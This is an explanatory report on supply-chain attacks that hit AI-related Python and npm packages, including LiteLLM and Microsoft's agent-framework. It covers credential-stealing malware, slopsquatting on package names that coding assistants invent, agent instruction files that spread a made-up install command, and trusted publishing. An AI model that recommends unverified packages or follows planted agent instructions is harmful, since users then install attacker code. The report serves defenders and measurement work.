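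KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) places the removal of 1.26.1 before the upload of 1.26.2 and concludes that removing a release did not stop the attacker from publishing. Endor Labs' times don't show which came first, but the conclusion holds either way because the attacker could still upload half an hour after a scanner had flagged the first version. A fast detector protects its own customers, but everyone else remains exposed until PyPI blocks the project or its owner revokes the credential.

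The attacker used those 33 minutes to improve the malware. Both versions ran through a startup file, but Read (2026) found in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis for Wiz, that 1.26.2 used different file names, so a search for the first version's names would miss it. The stealer also set a marker that stopped it from running again in processes it had started. This avoided the mistake that had crashed a machine and exposed the LiteLLM attack in March. The malicious releases still relied on the framework's genuine core, so users' programs kept working normally.

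The attacker mainly wanted access to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The stealer read environment variables whose names suggested secrets, looked for similar values in up to 300 other running programs and copied up to 60 credential files, including access tokens for the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Azure can give a program a managed identity, which lets it obtain short-lived access tokens without a stored password. Malicious code on the same machine can request these tokens too, and the stealer did so for 12 Azure services, including file storage, machine learning and the service that stores secrets.

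Version 1.26.2 added a similar request on GitHub Actions. Some workflows can request a signed statement of their identity from GitHub, and if a company has configured Azure to trust that workflow, Azure grants access in exchange for the statement. Storing no passwords on a build machine is good practice, but it gives little protection while an attacker's code is running there.

According to KBY Technologies, the security company JFrog warned that the standard command for uninstalling the package starts Python, which runs the stealer again. It is safer to delete the startup file with a tool that doesn't use the affected Python environment.

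Microsoft had not explained the cause by 22 November, the date of KBY Technologies' account. Read gives several reasons to suspect a direct upload to PyPI. Microsoft's repository had no release or tag for 1.26.1, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. Microsoft normally publishes a wheel and a source distribution together, along with a matching version of the framework's core, but 1.26.1 came only as a wheel and still required the previous core. The attacker therefore probably bypassed the normal release process, but it is unclear from this evidence whether they used a stolen API token, a hijacked PyPI account or some other route.

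The news site The Register suggested that someone had accessed an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. KBY Technologies points out that nobody else has confirmed this. Microsoft told The Register that it had made some repositories private while it investigated malicious content. This is consistent with a problem on GitHub but could also have been a precaution.

A stolen token is a reasonable suspicion because in May attackers stole the PyPI token for durabletask, another of Microsoft's Python packages, and published malicious versions of it. Read has found no link between that theft and the November attack.

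### Why attackers want gateways, trainers and agent frameworks

A gateway such as LiteLLM holds a key for each model provider that a company pays. A thief can use these keys at the company's expense or sell them. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, says that the attacker "compromised one package and got the keys to everything", which is only a slight exaggeration for a company that keeps its gateway's keys and its cloud passwords on one machine.

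Besides its cloud credentials, a training job may hold a token for uploading models to a sharing site. An attacker with that token could replace a model that other people download. Lightning's developers asked users to replace service account credentials, which automated jobs use, as well as ordinary keys.

Agent frameworks need access to other systems for tasks such as searching files, querying databases and sending messages. A stealer running in an agent's environment can gain whatever permissions the agent's owner has given it. The attacker in the agent-framework case was clearly targeting such users, because the stealer looked for environment variables connected with OpenAI, Hugging Face and Microsoft's own AI service.

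The LiteLLM attack shows fewer signs of such planning. The stealer was general-purpose, and the same attackers also hit insurance software on npm and a telephone library. They may have chosen LiteLLM simply because its upload token was among the credentials they had collected from users of Trivy. LiteLLM's popularity then made this attack far more damaging than most of their others.

These packages also depend on one another. LiteLLM's notice warned that agent frameworks and other tools could have installed the malicious version as a dependency, even if the user never asked for LiteLLM. A project can reduce this risk by using fewer packages. In May, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai in the same wave of attacks that hit TanStack. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly over the web instead of installing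 Mistral's library.

### Exposed credentials and abused credentials

A credential is exposed if malicious code could have read it, stolen if the attacker received a copy, and abused if someone then used it. The evidence for each is quite different, but news reports often treat exposed credentials as though they had been abused.

The evidence that attackers abused stolen credentials in March 2026 comes from the packages they published. The infected npm packages show that they used stolen npm tokens, and the malicious LiteLLM releases show that they could use that project's PyPI credentials. Exposure among people who installed LiteLLM was very wide, but there is no reliable public count of the credentials the attackers received or used. Akamai reports that the ransomware group Vect announced a partnership with TeamPCP. The announcement is a reason to expect extortion of companies whose credentials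 the attackers held, but it doesn't show that any extortion took place.

The estimate is tighter for the agent-framework attack, in which the attacker received data from at most 50 machines and probably fewer. The stealer sent its data to a free website that records incoming requests, and Read confirmed that the site had captured at most 50. Each run of the stealer sent one request, and a single machine could run it many times. The estimate is plausible because the package had about 41,000 downloads a week, or fewer than 200 in an average 45 minutes.

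Some of the attempted thefts may have failed. KBY Technologies reports that JFrog found an error in the stealer's request for an Azure DevOps token (for Microsoft's build service) that would have prevented it from working. It also reports that the security company StepSecurity had not confirmed that Azure issued any of the tokens the stealer requested. But the pipeline's existing access token could still leak if a build step had it in an environment variable. Fifty sets of data can also cause serious harm if one includes a credential for publishing a popular package.

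A victim usually can't tell whether attackers will use an exposed credential. On 5 June, attackers put malicious files into a Microsoft repository through the same contributor's account that was compromised in the durabletask attack of 19 May. The files would run when a developer opened the project in certain code editors or started an AI coding assistant there. StepSecurity concluded that either someone had failed to replace all the contributor's credentials after the first attack or the attackers had stolen the new ones.

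Datadog advises treating every installation of the malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx versions as a full exposure, unless the owner can prove that the code never ran. It recommends first replacing credentials that can publish code, control build pipelines, read shared secrets or create cloud machines. Projects that held an upload token on an affected machine should also check what they have published since, because their users may already have installed a malicious release.

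## Lookalike and invented package names

An attacker can publish a lookalike package with only a free account and a name that nobody has registered, whereas the attackers who took over LiteLLM needed its upload token. Protecting the genuine project's build and credentials doesn't prevent this attack, because the victim installs a different package.

In typosquatting, the attacker registers a misspelling of a known name. Toda and Mori describe a package called ethereim, one letter away from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Its installation code checked for Windows and then downloaded more code. In combosquatting, the attacker adds a plausible word to a correctly spelt brand name, for example to pass off a fake client as a way to connect programs to a popular AI model. Volunteers publish many honest clients of this kind, so an unofficial origin is not suspicious in itself.

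Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, an error called package hallucination. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers one of these invented names and so controls what the next person to follow the same advice will install. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented the attack in 2023. Nesbitt (2025) recalls that Seth Larson suggested the term "slopsquatting" in a conversation between them in April 2025.

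It is hard to say how common lookalikes are among malicious packages. Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, examined a random sample of 370 malicious PyPI packages and marked 18 instances of combosquatting, so at most one package in twenty used it. But their classification has no separate entry for misspelt names.

### Fake AI clients and toolkits

On 29 January 2025, while DeepSeek was in the news for its R1 model, someone uploaded packages named deepseeek and deepseekai to PyPI. The security company Positive Technologies found that the packages collected details of the user and machine and copied environment variables. PyPI removed them the same day. The uploader's account dated from 2023 and had been inactive, so a rule against new accounts would not have stopped the upload.

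Fake clients for ChatGPT and Claude lasted much longer. In November 2024, Kaspersky reported that gptplus and claudeai-eng had been on PyPI for about a year, with more than 1,700 downloads each. They gave users a working chatbot demo, which probably delayed suspicion, but also installed a program called JarkaStealer. The program stole browser data, screenshots and session tokens from applications such as Telegram and Discord.

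In May 2025, ReversingLabs found three packages that posed as a development kit from Alibaba's AI labs but had none of the promised features. When a program imported one of them, it loaded a PyTorch model file from inside the package. The malicious code was in that file, which used pickle, an older format that can carry code. A scanner that read only the Python source files would have missed most of the attack. The code collected information about the machine and the user's Git configuration. The three packages had about 1,600 downloads in less than a day.

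The 2026 cases have fewer published details. OffSeq's *nebulallm (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026) describes a package, reported on 25 October, that downloaded a script during installation. The script then downloaded a Windows program library. OffSeq calls this typosquatting but doesn't name a package that it imitates. The name looks more like an invented product name, chosen to attract people searching for language-model tools.

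Xygeni's *Malicious Code Digest 82* (2026) reports nine versions of wormgpt-cli on npm on 7 August, and a companion package, gpt-terminal-cli. WormGPT is a language-model tool sold to criminals, so the likely victims of wormgpt-cli included people looking for help with phishing or malware.

### How often models invented names in 2024

The main study of invented package names is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The study tested three of OpenAI's GPT models and 13 open models on requests for Python and JavaScript code. Half the requests came from popular questions on the programming help site Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

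The models produced 576,000 code samples. It is hard to tell which packages a sample needs, because import statements name modules, and a module's name can differ from its package's name. Spracklen and colleagues therefore took package names from any install commands in the answers, then asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages the original task needed. They compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024.

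Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 440,445 (19.7 percent) did not exist on the relevant registry, including 205,474 distinct names. On average, the GPT models invented 5.2 percent of their package names and the open models invented 21.7 percent. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent.

The 19.7 percent is a share of package names, not of answers, and it mostly reflects the open models. Install commands appeared in only 7 percent of the output, so most of the names probably came from the follow-up questions. Spracklen and colleagues meant these questions to imitate a programmer who gets an error about a missing package and asks the model what to install. That is realistic, but a programmer who never asks would probably see fewer invented names.

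An attacker also needs the model to repeat the name. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name recurred in all ten runs for 43 percent of the prompts and in none for 39 percent. Restricting the models to their most probable words didn't reduce the error rate. Many invented names are therefore repeatable, and an attacker can find them by asking the models questions that programmers are likely to ask.

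Most invented names did not look like typing errors. Only 13.4 percent of the invented Python names were within two single-character changes of a real package's name, and 48.6 percent were at least six changes away. Of the invented Python names, 8.7 percent matched real JavaScript packages, and very few matched packages that had once been on PyPI but were no longer there.

In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas gives a popular breakdown of the study's results: 38 percent blends of real names, 13 percent typing variants and 51 percent pure inventions. These percentages add up to 102. They appear to come from the edit distances, which cannot show how a model arrived at a name.

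### Measurements on newer models

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. He checked the names against the live registries in November. Depending on the model, 2.2 to 3.4 percent of answers contained at least one invented name. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found in tests of eight models that smaller models still do much worse.

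| Study | Models | Invented share of package names |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 3 GPT models | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 13 open models | 21.7% |
| Churilov | 5 models, including one open model | 3.6–5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* | 8 models, some very small | 24.7% (Python only) |

Churilov concludes that the newer models are about as accurate as the best commercial models of 2024, and that the large gap between open and commercial models has disappeared among the best models. The second conclusion is based on one open model. The comparison with 2024 is also inexact, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues considered import statements unsuitable and asked the models for package names instead.

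Small changes in method can greatly affect the rates. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some modules from real packages as invented names and relied on outdated package lists. Correcting these and a few other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. In the study of eight models, the Python rate would have been 32.3 percent if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python as invented packages.

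All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, 88 of them for Python. An attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several companies' assistants. Just over half of the 104 are one edit away from a registered package's name, so they look much more like typing errors than the names in the 2024 study did. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160 in fees to model providers.

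These tests did not cover assistants that look up packages before recommending them. In the study of eight models, giving the models relevant package information before they answered cut the Python rate from 24.7 to 11.5 percent. Spracklen and colleagues reduced one DeepSeek model's rate from 16.1 to 2.7 percent by retraining it on valid answers, but its score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4 to 25.3 percent.

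Looking up a package name in the registry works as a check only if an attacker hasn't already registered that name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small, locally run models already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. An existing package may also be harmless but wrong. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) describes a model recommending tabula for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package is tabula-py, while tabula formats plain-text tables and was last updated in 2012.

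### Have attackers used invented names?

Churilov checked 2,282 invented names about six months after the models produced them and found that 25, or about 1 percent, had been registered. One was an npm package that contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was openly declared as a reservation, and a third was empty. Churilov did not inspect the code in the other 22.

This shows that at least one invented name later carried malware, but not that the attacker got the name from a model. Churilov had no comparison group of equally plausible names that models had not invented. Honest programmers also choose plausible names, and might have registered 1 percent of the names in such a group.

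The study also accidentally tested whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Churilov privately sent PyPI and the security company Socket an earlier list of names that all five models invented, then exposed it in a public repository the next day by mistake. One of the 104 names still considered invented was later registered, which is about the same rate as for names that stayed private. With so few registrations, Churilov could have missed a moderate increase.

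The models recommended at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages the registries had already removed. If a registry allowed someone to reuse one of these names, an attacker could register it without having to find a new hallucinated name.

Researchers have linked slopsquatting to PhantomRaven, a campaign that ran on npm from August to October 2025. Koi Security found 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total. The published packages looked harmless, but during installation npm fetched a hidden dependency from the attacker's server. That dependency stole npm, GitHub and build-system credentials. Koi Security says the attacker chose names that AI assistants invent, such as unused-imports, a shortened form of the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports.

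That example may have a simpler explanation. ESLint, the tool this plugin extends, lets users omit the "eslint-plugin-" prefix in their settings, so a person could easily copy the short name from a configuration file. Other names on Koi Security's list look like those of companies' internal packages, which would suit dependency confusion. Koi Security says victims installed the packages on AI advice, but it publishes no conversations or logs to support this. Durnas claims only that the names fit the pattern, and says nobody can prove what the attackers intended.

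Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* identified 846 malicious packages in a campaign discovered in August 2026. Many accounts each published a few of them. According to The Hacker News (2026), the packages installed a remote-access tool and a credential stealer. Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware, which reported the first package, said the names appeared to be either invented by AI or randomly misspelled.

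Two experiments provide better evidence that people and automated tools install packages with invented names. In early 2024, Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package, huggingface-cli, for Hugging Face's command-line tool. He uploaded an empty package under that name. Durnas reports that it received more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months and that Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into one of its public repositories.

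The other case involved instructions written for AI agents. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, found 237 GitHub repositories that told agents to run react-codeshift, an npm package that had never existed. The name blended the names of two real tools. Eriksen traced every copy of the error to a single commit of 47 AI-written instruction files. He registered the name in January 2026, before an attacker could. The package then received one to four downloads on each of the next five days, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions.

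Attackers have also registered web domains that language models made up. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) reports two cases, one with a domain resembling a postal service's and the other a bank's. In July, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that researchers had used the same general weakness to run code through popular AI assistants.

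Slopsquatting is therefore practical, and attackers have probably tried it. But none of these cases documents a complete attack, in which someone registers a name taken from a model's output and a victim installs the malware because a model recommended it.

### How mirrors and scanners inflate download counts

A new package receives downloads even if nobody wants it. Mirrors copy new releases automatically, and security companies fetch them to check for malware. Eriksen found that npm packages registered under unused names typically get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day and none afterwards. The react-codeshift package had about 74 on its first day, so the few downloads that followed are much better evidence of use.

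At Eriksen's rate, PhantomRaven's 126 packages would have received between 7,560 and 12,600 automatic downloads on their first days. New versions would have added more, because mirrors and scanners also fetch those. The 86,000 downloads could still include many victims, but Koi Security doesn't separate victims' downloads from automated ones.

The two DeepSeek lookalikes had 222 downloads in total. Positive Technologies attributed 36 of these to pip and a common mirroring program, and the other 186 to browsers, scripts and other tools. Fewer than 36 downloads therefore came through pip, the normal installer.

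Researchers sometimes report downloads as infections. Ryan and colleagues write that a PyPI package called soopsocks infected 2,653 Windows systems in September 2025, but news reports gave that figure as its number of downloads.

How long a package has been available also matters. Toda and Mori mention a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and was downloaded 37,100 times while it was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. That averages roughly 28 downloads a day over more than three and a half years, which is harder to attribute to the first wave of automatic copying. We cannot tell from the count how many of the machines that downloaded it held Amazon credentials.

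### Name checks and reserved names

Registries can refuse names that are too close to existing ones. Durnas says npm does this, citing crossenv, a malicious 2017 imitation of cross-env. PyPI ignores capitalization and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as the same character, so an attacker can't create a separate project by changing only those.

A broader check would block many legitimate projects. PyPI has about 857,000 package names and npm has 4.2 million, and Churilov found that 81 of the 104 names invented by all five models were within two edits of an existing package name. Those names aren't a random sample of what honest programmers choose, but the result suggests that a two-edit rule would reject a large share of short, sensible names. Comparing new names only with popular packages would cause fewer false alarms but protect smaller projects less.

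Brand names are harder to police. PyTorch Lightning comes from a different organisation than PyTorch, and many other legitimate add-ons include the name of the tool they extend, so a ban on using another project's name would block them along with the fakes. A similarity check also can't protect a company with no package on the registry, because there is no existing name to compare with.

PyPI also keeps a list of prohibited names. When Churilov sent it about 120 names that models had invented, PyPI replied that outsiders could still register 41. A few of the others were unavailable because existing packages already had those names. Blocking the 41 would inconvenience few people, but Spracklen and colleagues found 76,489 different invented names for Python alone. Banning all of them would make many useful names unavailable, and newer models would invent others.

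A registry could use logs of failed requests to choose which names to reserve. The logs show which missing packages people and programs try to install, so the registry could block the few names with steady demand and leave thousands of rarely requested ones available. An attacker with access to the same logs could use them to choose which names to register. Nesbitt and Larson were discussing these logs when they came up with the word "slopsquatting".

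Npm has another protection called scopes, which are name prefixes controlled by a single owner. Four of the 16 npm names that all five models invented began with a prefix belonging to Ember, a web framework, so an outsider could not register them. PyPI has no scopes. Adding them would protect new names under a company's prefix, but wouldn't help users who ask for an older name without a prefix.

None of these measures stops an attacker whose packages don't imitate existing ones. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes a campaign active since September whose packages posed as ordinary utilities, such as a working mail parser. The attacker split the malicious code between two packages from different accounts, so no single package's name or contents revealed the attack.

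In March 2024, PyPI temporarily suspended new package uploads to stop a flood of typosquats. This protected users but also prevented honest developers from publishing.

Durnas recommends checking who published a package and when, because download counts can mislead. Following the install instructions on the project's own website is usually safer than relying on an AI assistant's memory. But even a large company's instructions can contain an invented name, as Alibaba's copied command did.

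## Trusted publishing: replacing stored upload tokens

Attackers used stored API tokens to publish malicious versions of Ultralytics and LiteLLM. Trusted publishing replaces these tokens with short-lived upload credentials for a registered workflow.

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 (PyPI, 2023), and about 45,000 projects had set it up by November 2025 (PyPI, 2025). LiteLLM adopted it after the March attack, but in October 2026 attackers published another malicious version, this time through the project's own release pipeline.

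### How a workflow identifies itself

Trusted publishing relies on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one online service confirm a user's or program's identity to another. The service that confirms the identity is called the identity provider, which is GitHub for projects that build on GitHub Actions.

A maintainer first logs in to PyPI and enters the names of the repository and the workflow that may publish the package. These names are usually public already. As Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) explains, the maintainer does this only once and, unlike with an API token, only on one side, so there is no secret to copy from PyPI into GitHub. Each release then goes through these steps:

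1. The release job asks GitHub for an identity token, a short signed document that makes statements (called claims) about the job, such as which repository and workflow it belongs to.
2. The job sends the identity token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature. An attacker who knows exactly what the claims should be still can't forge a token without GitHub's private signing key.
3. PyPI compares the claims with the publishers that projects have registered.
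4. If it finds a match, PyPI returns an upload token that lasts up to 15 minutes.
5. The job uploads its files with this token, just as it would with an ordinary API token.

PyPI exchanges the identity token for one of its own, although accepting the identity token directly would save a step. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* gives several reasons, including that leaked PyPI tokens are much easier to find than leaked identity tokens, which look mostly like random text. All PyPI tokens start with the same few characters, so GitHub's scanner can recognise one in a public repository and PyPI can revoke it.

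### Which fields have to match

In this invented example, a company called Acme publishes a package from the GitHub repository acme/kernels. It has registered the workflow release.yml and a GitHub environment called "release" with PyPI. PyPI has looked up and stored the permanent ID number of Acme's GitHub account.

| Job that asks for a credential | Repository | Workflow | Environment | Owner's ID | PyPI's response |
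|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's normal release | acme/kernels | release.yml | release | 5150 | Issues it |
| A test job in the same repository | acme/kernels | test.yml | none | 5150 | Refuses |
| A release from a stranger's copy | stranger/kernels | release.yml | release | 8086 | Refuses |
| A release by someone who took over the name "acme" after the company gave it up | acme/kernels | release.yml | release | 9001 | Refuses |
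| An altered release.yml that skips the environment | acme/kernels | release.yml | none | 5150 | Refuses |
| An altered release.yml that uses the environment | acme/kernels | release.yml | release | 5150 | Issues it |

PyPI checks the owner's ID because GitHub lets people claim abandoned account names. But PyPI checks only the workflow's file name, not its contents, so anyone who can edit release.yml can get a credential to upload whatever the edited workflow builds.

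The environment can make this much harder. Maintainers can list required reviewers for a GitHub environment, and GitHub then holds any job that uses the environment until one of them approves it. If the maintainers also register the environment's name with PyPI, an attacker who edits the workflow can't simply remove the approval step, because PyPI would reject the resulting identity token. If Acme had set up the environment on GitHub but not registered it with PyPI, the attacker could delete the workflow's reference to it and publish without approval.

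The guide *How to publish to PyPI using GitHub Actions securely* recommends required reviewers. It also suggests creating an environment even if it has no rules at first, so that they are easy to add later.

Required review is most useful against a release that nobody expected. It gives less protection when the maintainers want a release but the build has been compromised, for example through a poisoned cache, because the reviewer sees a normal request at the expected time. Approving a run also doesn't require inspecting the files it will upload.

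### No stored token to steal

The main argument for trusted publishing is that it leaves no stored token for attackers to steal. Stored tokens leak in large numbers. In September 2025, attackers targeted PyPI tokens through altered GitHub Actions workflows. PyPI (2025) found no compromised PyPI accounts, but it invalidated the affected tokens and recommended that the maintainers switch to trusted publishing. PyPI also revoked tokens that the Shai-Hulud attacks, a worm campaign on npm, had exposed in compromised repositories. Automatic scanning misses some leaked tokens. GitGuardian found PyPI tokens on GitHub that still worked, although scanners should already have detected them and triggered their revocation.

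A project gets this benefit only if it revokes its old tokens. PyPI still accepts them after the project registers a trusted publisher, which is why the attacker could compromise Ultralytics again with a leftover token in December 2024.

An attacker who takes over a project owner's PyPI account can create a new API token or register a different repository as a publisher, so two-factor authentication still matters. Flaws in PyPI's own permissions could also give the wrong person access. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security work, describes a Trail of Bits audit that produced 14 findings. One concerned teams that might have kept their access to a project after it moved to another organisation. PyPI's records showed that this had never happened, and its developers added a check to prevent it.

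### How much a short lifetime helps

An attacker can keep a stolen API token for months and use it after the owner thinks the danger has passed. With trusted publishing, a thief has to use a stolen credential almost immediately. A credential that turns up in an old build log is useless, and after an attack the maintainers have one fewer secret to replace.

But a program already running in the release job can steal the 15-minute credential and upload a malicious wheel in seconds, and the wheel stays on PyPI after the credential expires. Nesbitt's account of the guardrails-ai attack describes such a theft. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* also warns that an attacker who steals the identity token can keep exchanging it for new upload tokens until it expires.

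One theft may affect several packages because related projects often share a repository and a release workflow, and PyPI's upload token covers every project that lists that workflow as a publisher. An ordinary API token limited to one project would be narrower but last much longer.

The best protection is to keep other code away from the credential. GitHub doesn't give identity tokens to pull requests from forks, except under the dangerous pull_request_target trigger. PyPI recommends uploading from a separate job, which lets maintainers allow only that job to request an identity token.

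### Whoever controls the workflow can publish

Trusted publishing ties uploads to a workflow, but by default anyone who can commit freely to a repository can edit its workflows. For example, they can change the release workflow so that it can be started manually. PyPI advises treating a trusted publisher like an API token, so only people and code that should have the token should be able to trigger it.

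If the projects targeted in September 2025 had used trusted publishing, the attackers would have found no long-lived PyPI token to steal. But trusted publishing might not have stopped them from publishing, because they were able to change workflows, and anyone who can change the registered workflow can publish from it. To publish that way, they would have had to go through GitHub, which normally records each run.

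Besides required reviewers, a project can use tag protection rules, which can stop ordinary contributors from creating the version tags that start many release workflows.

Old registrations are also a risk. PyPI attaches a trusted publisher to a project, not to the person who registered it, so removing a maintainer does not remove a workflow they added, even one in a repository that only they control. PyPI recommends reviewing all publishers whenever a maintainer leaves. *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 npm began expiring new configurations unless the project successfully publishes with them within 48 hours. This removes abandoned or mistaken setups, but a departing maintainer's workflow would remain if it had published even once.

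### LiteLLM 1.107.0: from a leaked key to an approved release

After March, LiteLLM moved its release process to a separate repository, adopted trusted publishing and began signing its container images, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the October attack. An attacker got past all of these measures on 21 October.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's final account. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system whose AI agents could submit pull requests. LiteLLM noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

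On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the Agent Platform and found a token for GitHub's command-line program that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. Nobody had limited the token to what the agents needed, so the attacker had an owner's access to every repository. Two-factor authentication didn't help, because GitHub issues these tokens after the user has passed that check and doesn't require it again, even for sensitive changes to an organisation.

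That evening, the attacker ran workflows on temporary branches to collect the secrets available to LiteLLM's builds, including similar GitHub tokens from two engineers. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the workflows ran at 22:11 and 22:12 UTC and that the attacker deleted the runs minutes later. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows* (Zanki, 2026), an analysis for the security company Socket, also found that these workflows ran 11 days before the malicious release. During that time, LiteLLM might have noticed an intruder with full control of its code.

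On 21 October, the attacker tried to change the release repository to fetch LiteLLM's source from somewhere else. The attacker first proposed the change in the normal way, but this failed because few people could approve changes there. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change directly. After that, the pipeline took its code from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real BerriAI/litellm.

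The release still needed two people. LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, which worked only on one device in the company's office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

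Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, or 4:40 a.m. in California. At 11:53 the attacker began deleting the records of the release runs. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06, but LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23. The malicious container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Park cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads from PyPI, which includes mirrors and automated builds.

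### Which control failed

The attacker almost certainly uploaded the files through LiteLLM's trusted publisher. LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the release, and Jensen and Wang describe stolen GitHub tokens but no stolen PyPI token in their account of it. Microsoft's analysis by Mandava and colleagues focuses on the malware's startup hooks and adds little about the upload route.

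The published files fit LiteLLM's account. Singh found that the source archive closely matched a genuine commit from that morning, apart from five edited files. One edit added a line to the build settings that put a folder containing the malware in the wheels. No public commit in LiteLLM's repository contains that line. The official tag for 1.107.0 pointed to an older commit whose version number was 1.108.0, so anyone who compared the package with its tag would have seen that something was wrong.

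PyPI could not detect this because it checks the repository in which the workflow runs, which was LiteLLM's real release repository. It does not check where the workflow gets its source code. PyPI would have refused an upload directly from the lookalike repository, because neither the name nor the owner's ID would have matched.

The relaxed approval rule was the last control to fail, but it probably wasn't decisive because, as Jensen and Wang point out, someone with the owner's token could have loosened or removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries in the audit logs. Under the usual rule, the attacker would have had to make one more conspicuous change, which somebody might have noticed before the release.

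The earlier failures mattered more. LiteLLM didn't revoke a key that it knew had leaked, and it had given an experimental service the most powerful GitHub access in the company. Trusted publishing had removed the stored PyPI token, but an attacker could now use a stored GitHub token to publish packages and do much else. The attackers in March needed only LiteLLM's upload token, while those in October needed the master key, the owner's token, changes to a restricted repository and two engineers' tokens, though the owner's token could have replaced the engineers' tokens.

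Early reports give a different cause. On 21 October, LiteLLM believed the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of one of its internal servers, and Park's summary repeats this. Jensen and Wang's account, published two days later, replaces that explanation.

LiteLLM responded by removing all but one member from its GitHub organisation and revoking all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers. In November, it stopped using a stored key to sign its container images. That change leaves one less secret to steal, but it would not have prevented the October attack, in which the attacker used the pipeline itself.

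A review step that a GitHub owner can't switch off has to be outside GitHub, like PyTorch's manual publishing step. But somebody at PyTorch then has to look after a credential, which is the problem trusted publishing was meant to solve. For a small project without a dedicated release team, trusted publishing with a required reviewer is probably still safer.

### Dependence on GitHub and a few other companies

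Trusted publishing also gives a handful of companies some control over who can upload to PyPI. If a software fault or stolen signing key led to GitHub identity tokens with false claims, an attacker could publish to any project that trusts GitHub without breaking into each one. *How to publish to PyPI using GitHub Actions securely* describes this dependence as a benefit because GitHub's security team takes over part of a project's security. Most volunteer maintainers could not protect a signing key as well as GitHub does.

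PyPI acknowledges that its scheme depends on the integrity of the identity provider. It has responded to the concern about concentration by supporting more providers. It supported only GitHub at first, but built the scheme on an open standard so that it could add others. PyPI (2024) announced an expansion in April 2024, and the list now includes GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState, a company that builds software packages. Trusted publishing is also optional. PyPI describes it as complementing API tokens, so a project can still publish from a laptop or its own server.

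Adding providers is slow. Larson explains in guidance for package registries that each one needs its own implementation because the claims that all OpenID Connect providers share do not identify a publisher safely enough. A university or company that runs its own build server therefore can't simply ask PyPI to trust it.

A project that leaves GitHub to avoid depending on it could end up with weaker checks. For GitLab, PyPI checks the owner's name but not a permanent ID, so a person who registers an abandoned name could publish to the old owner's projects. GitLab's identity tokens also identify only the main pipeline file, so any job in that pipeline can request one. With Google Cloud, any service that uses the registered account can publish, and PyPI advises against registering the default accounts because Google gives them to every new service.

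The seriousness of this objection depends on how a project published before. If it built its releases on GitHub and stored its PyPI token there, an attacker who controlled GitHub could already have stolen the token, so trusted publishing adds little new risk. A maintainer who used to upload from a personal computer does become newly dependent on the provider. For PyPI as a whole, there is a real risk of many simultaneous takeovers, but token thefts have already happened repeatedly, including at Ultralytics and LiteLLM. Given that record, trusted publishing is a good tradeoff, provided that projects can still publish by other means when a provider fails.

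### What PyPI has done about unused tokens

After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI considered revoking idle tokens automatically, but it does not appear to have done so. The revocations it announced in 2025 followed signs that particular tokens had leaked, and an idle token that nobody has reported can still work years later.

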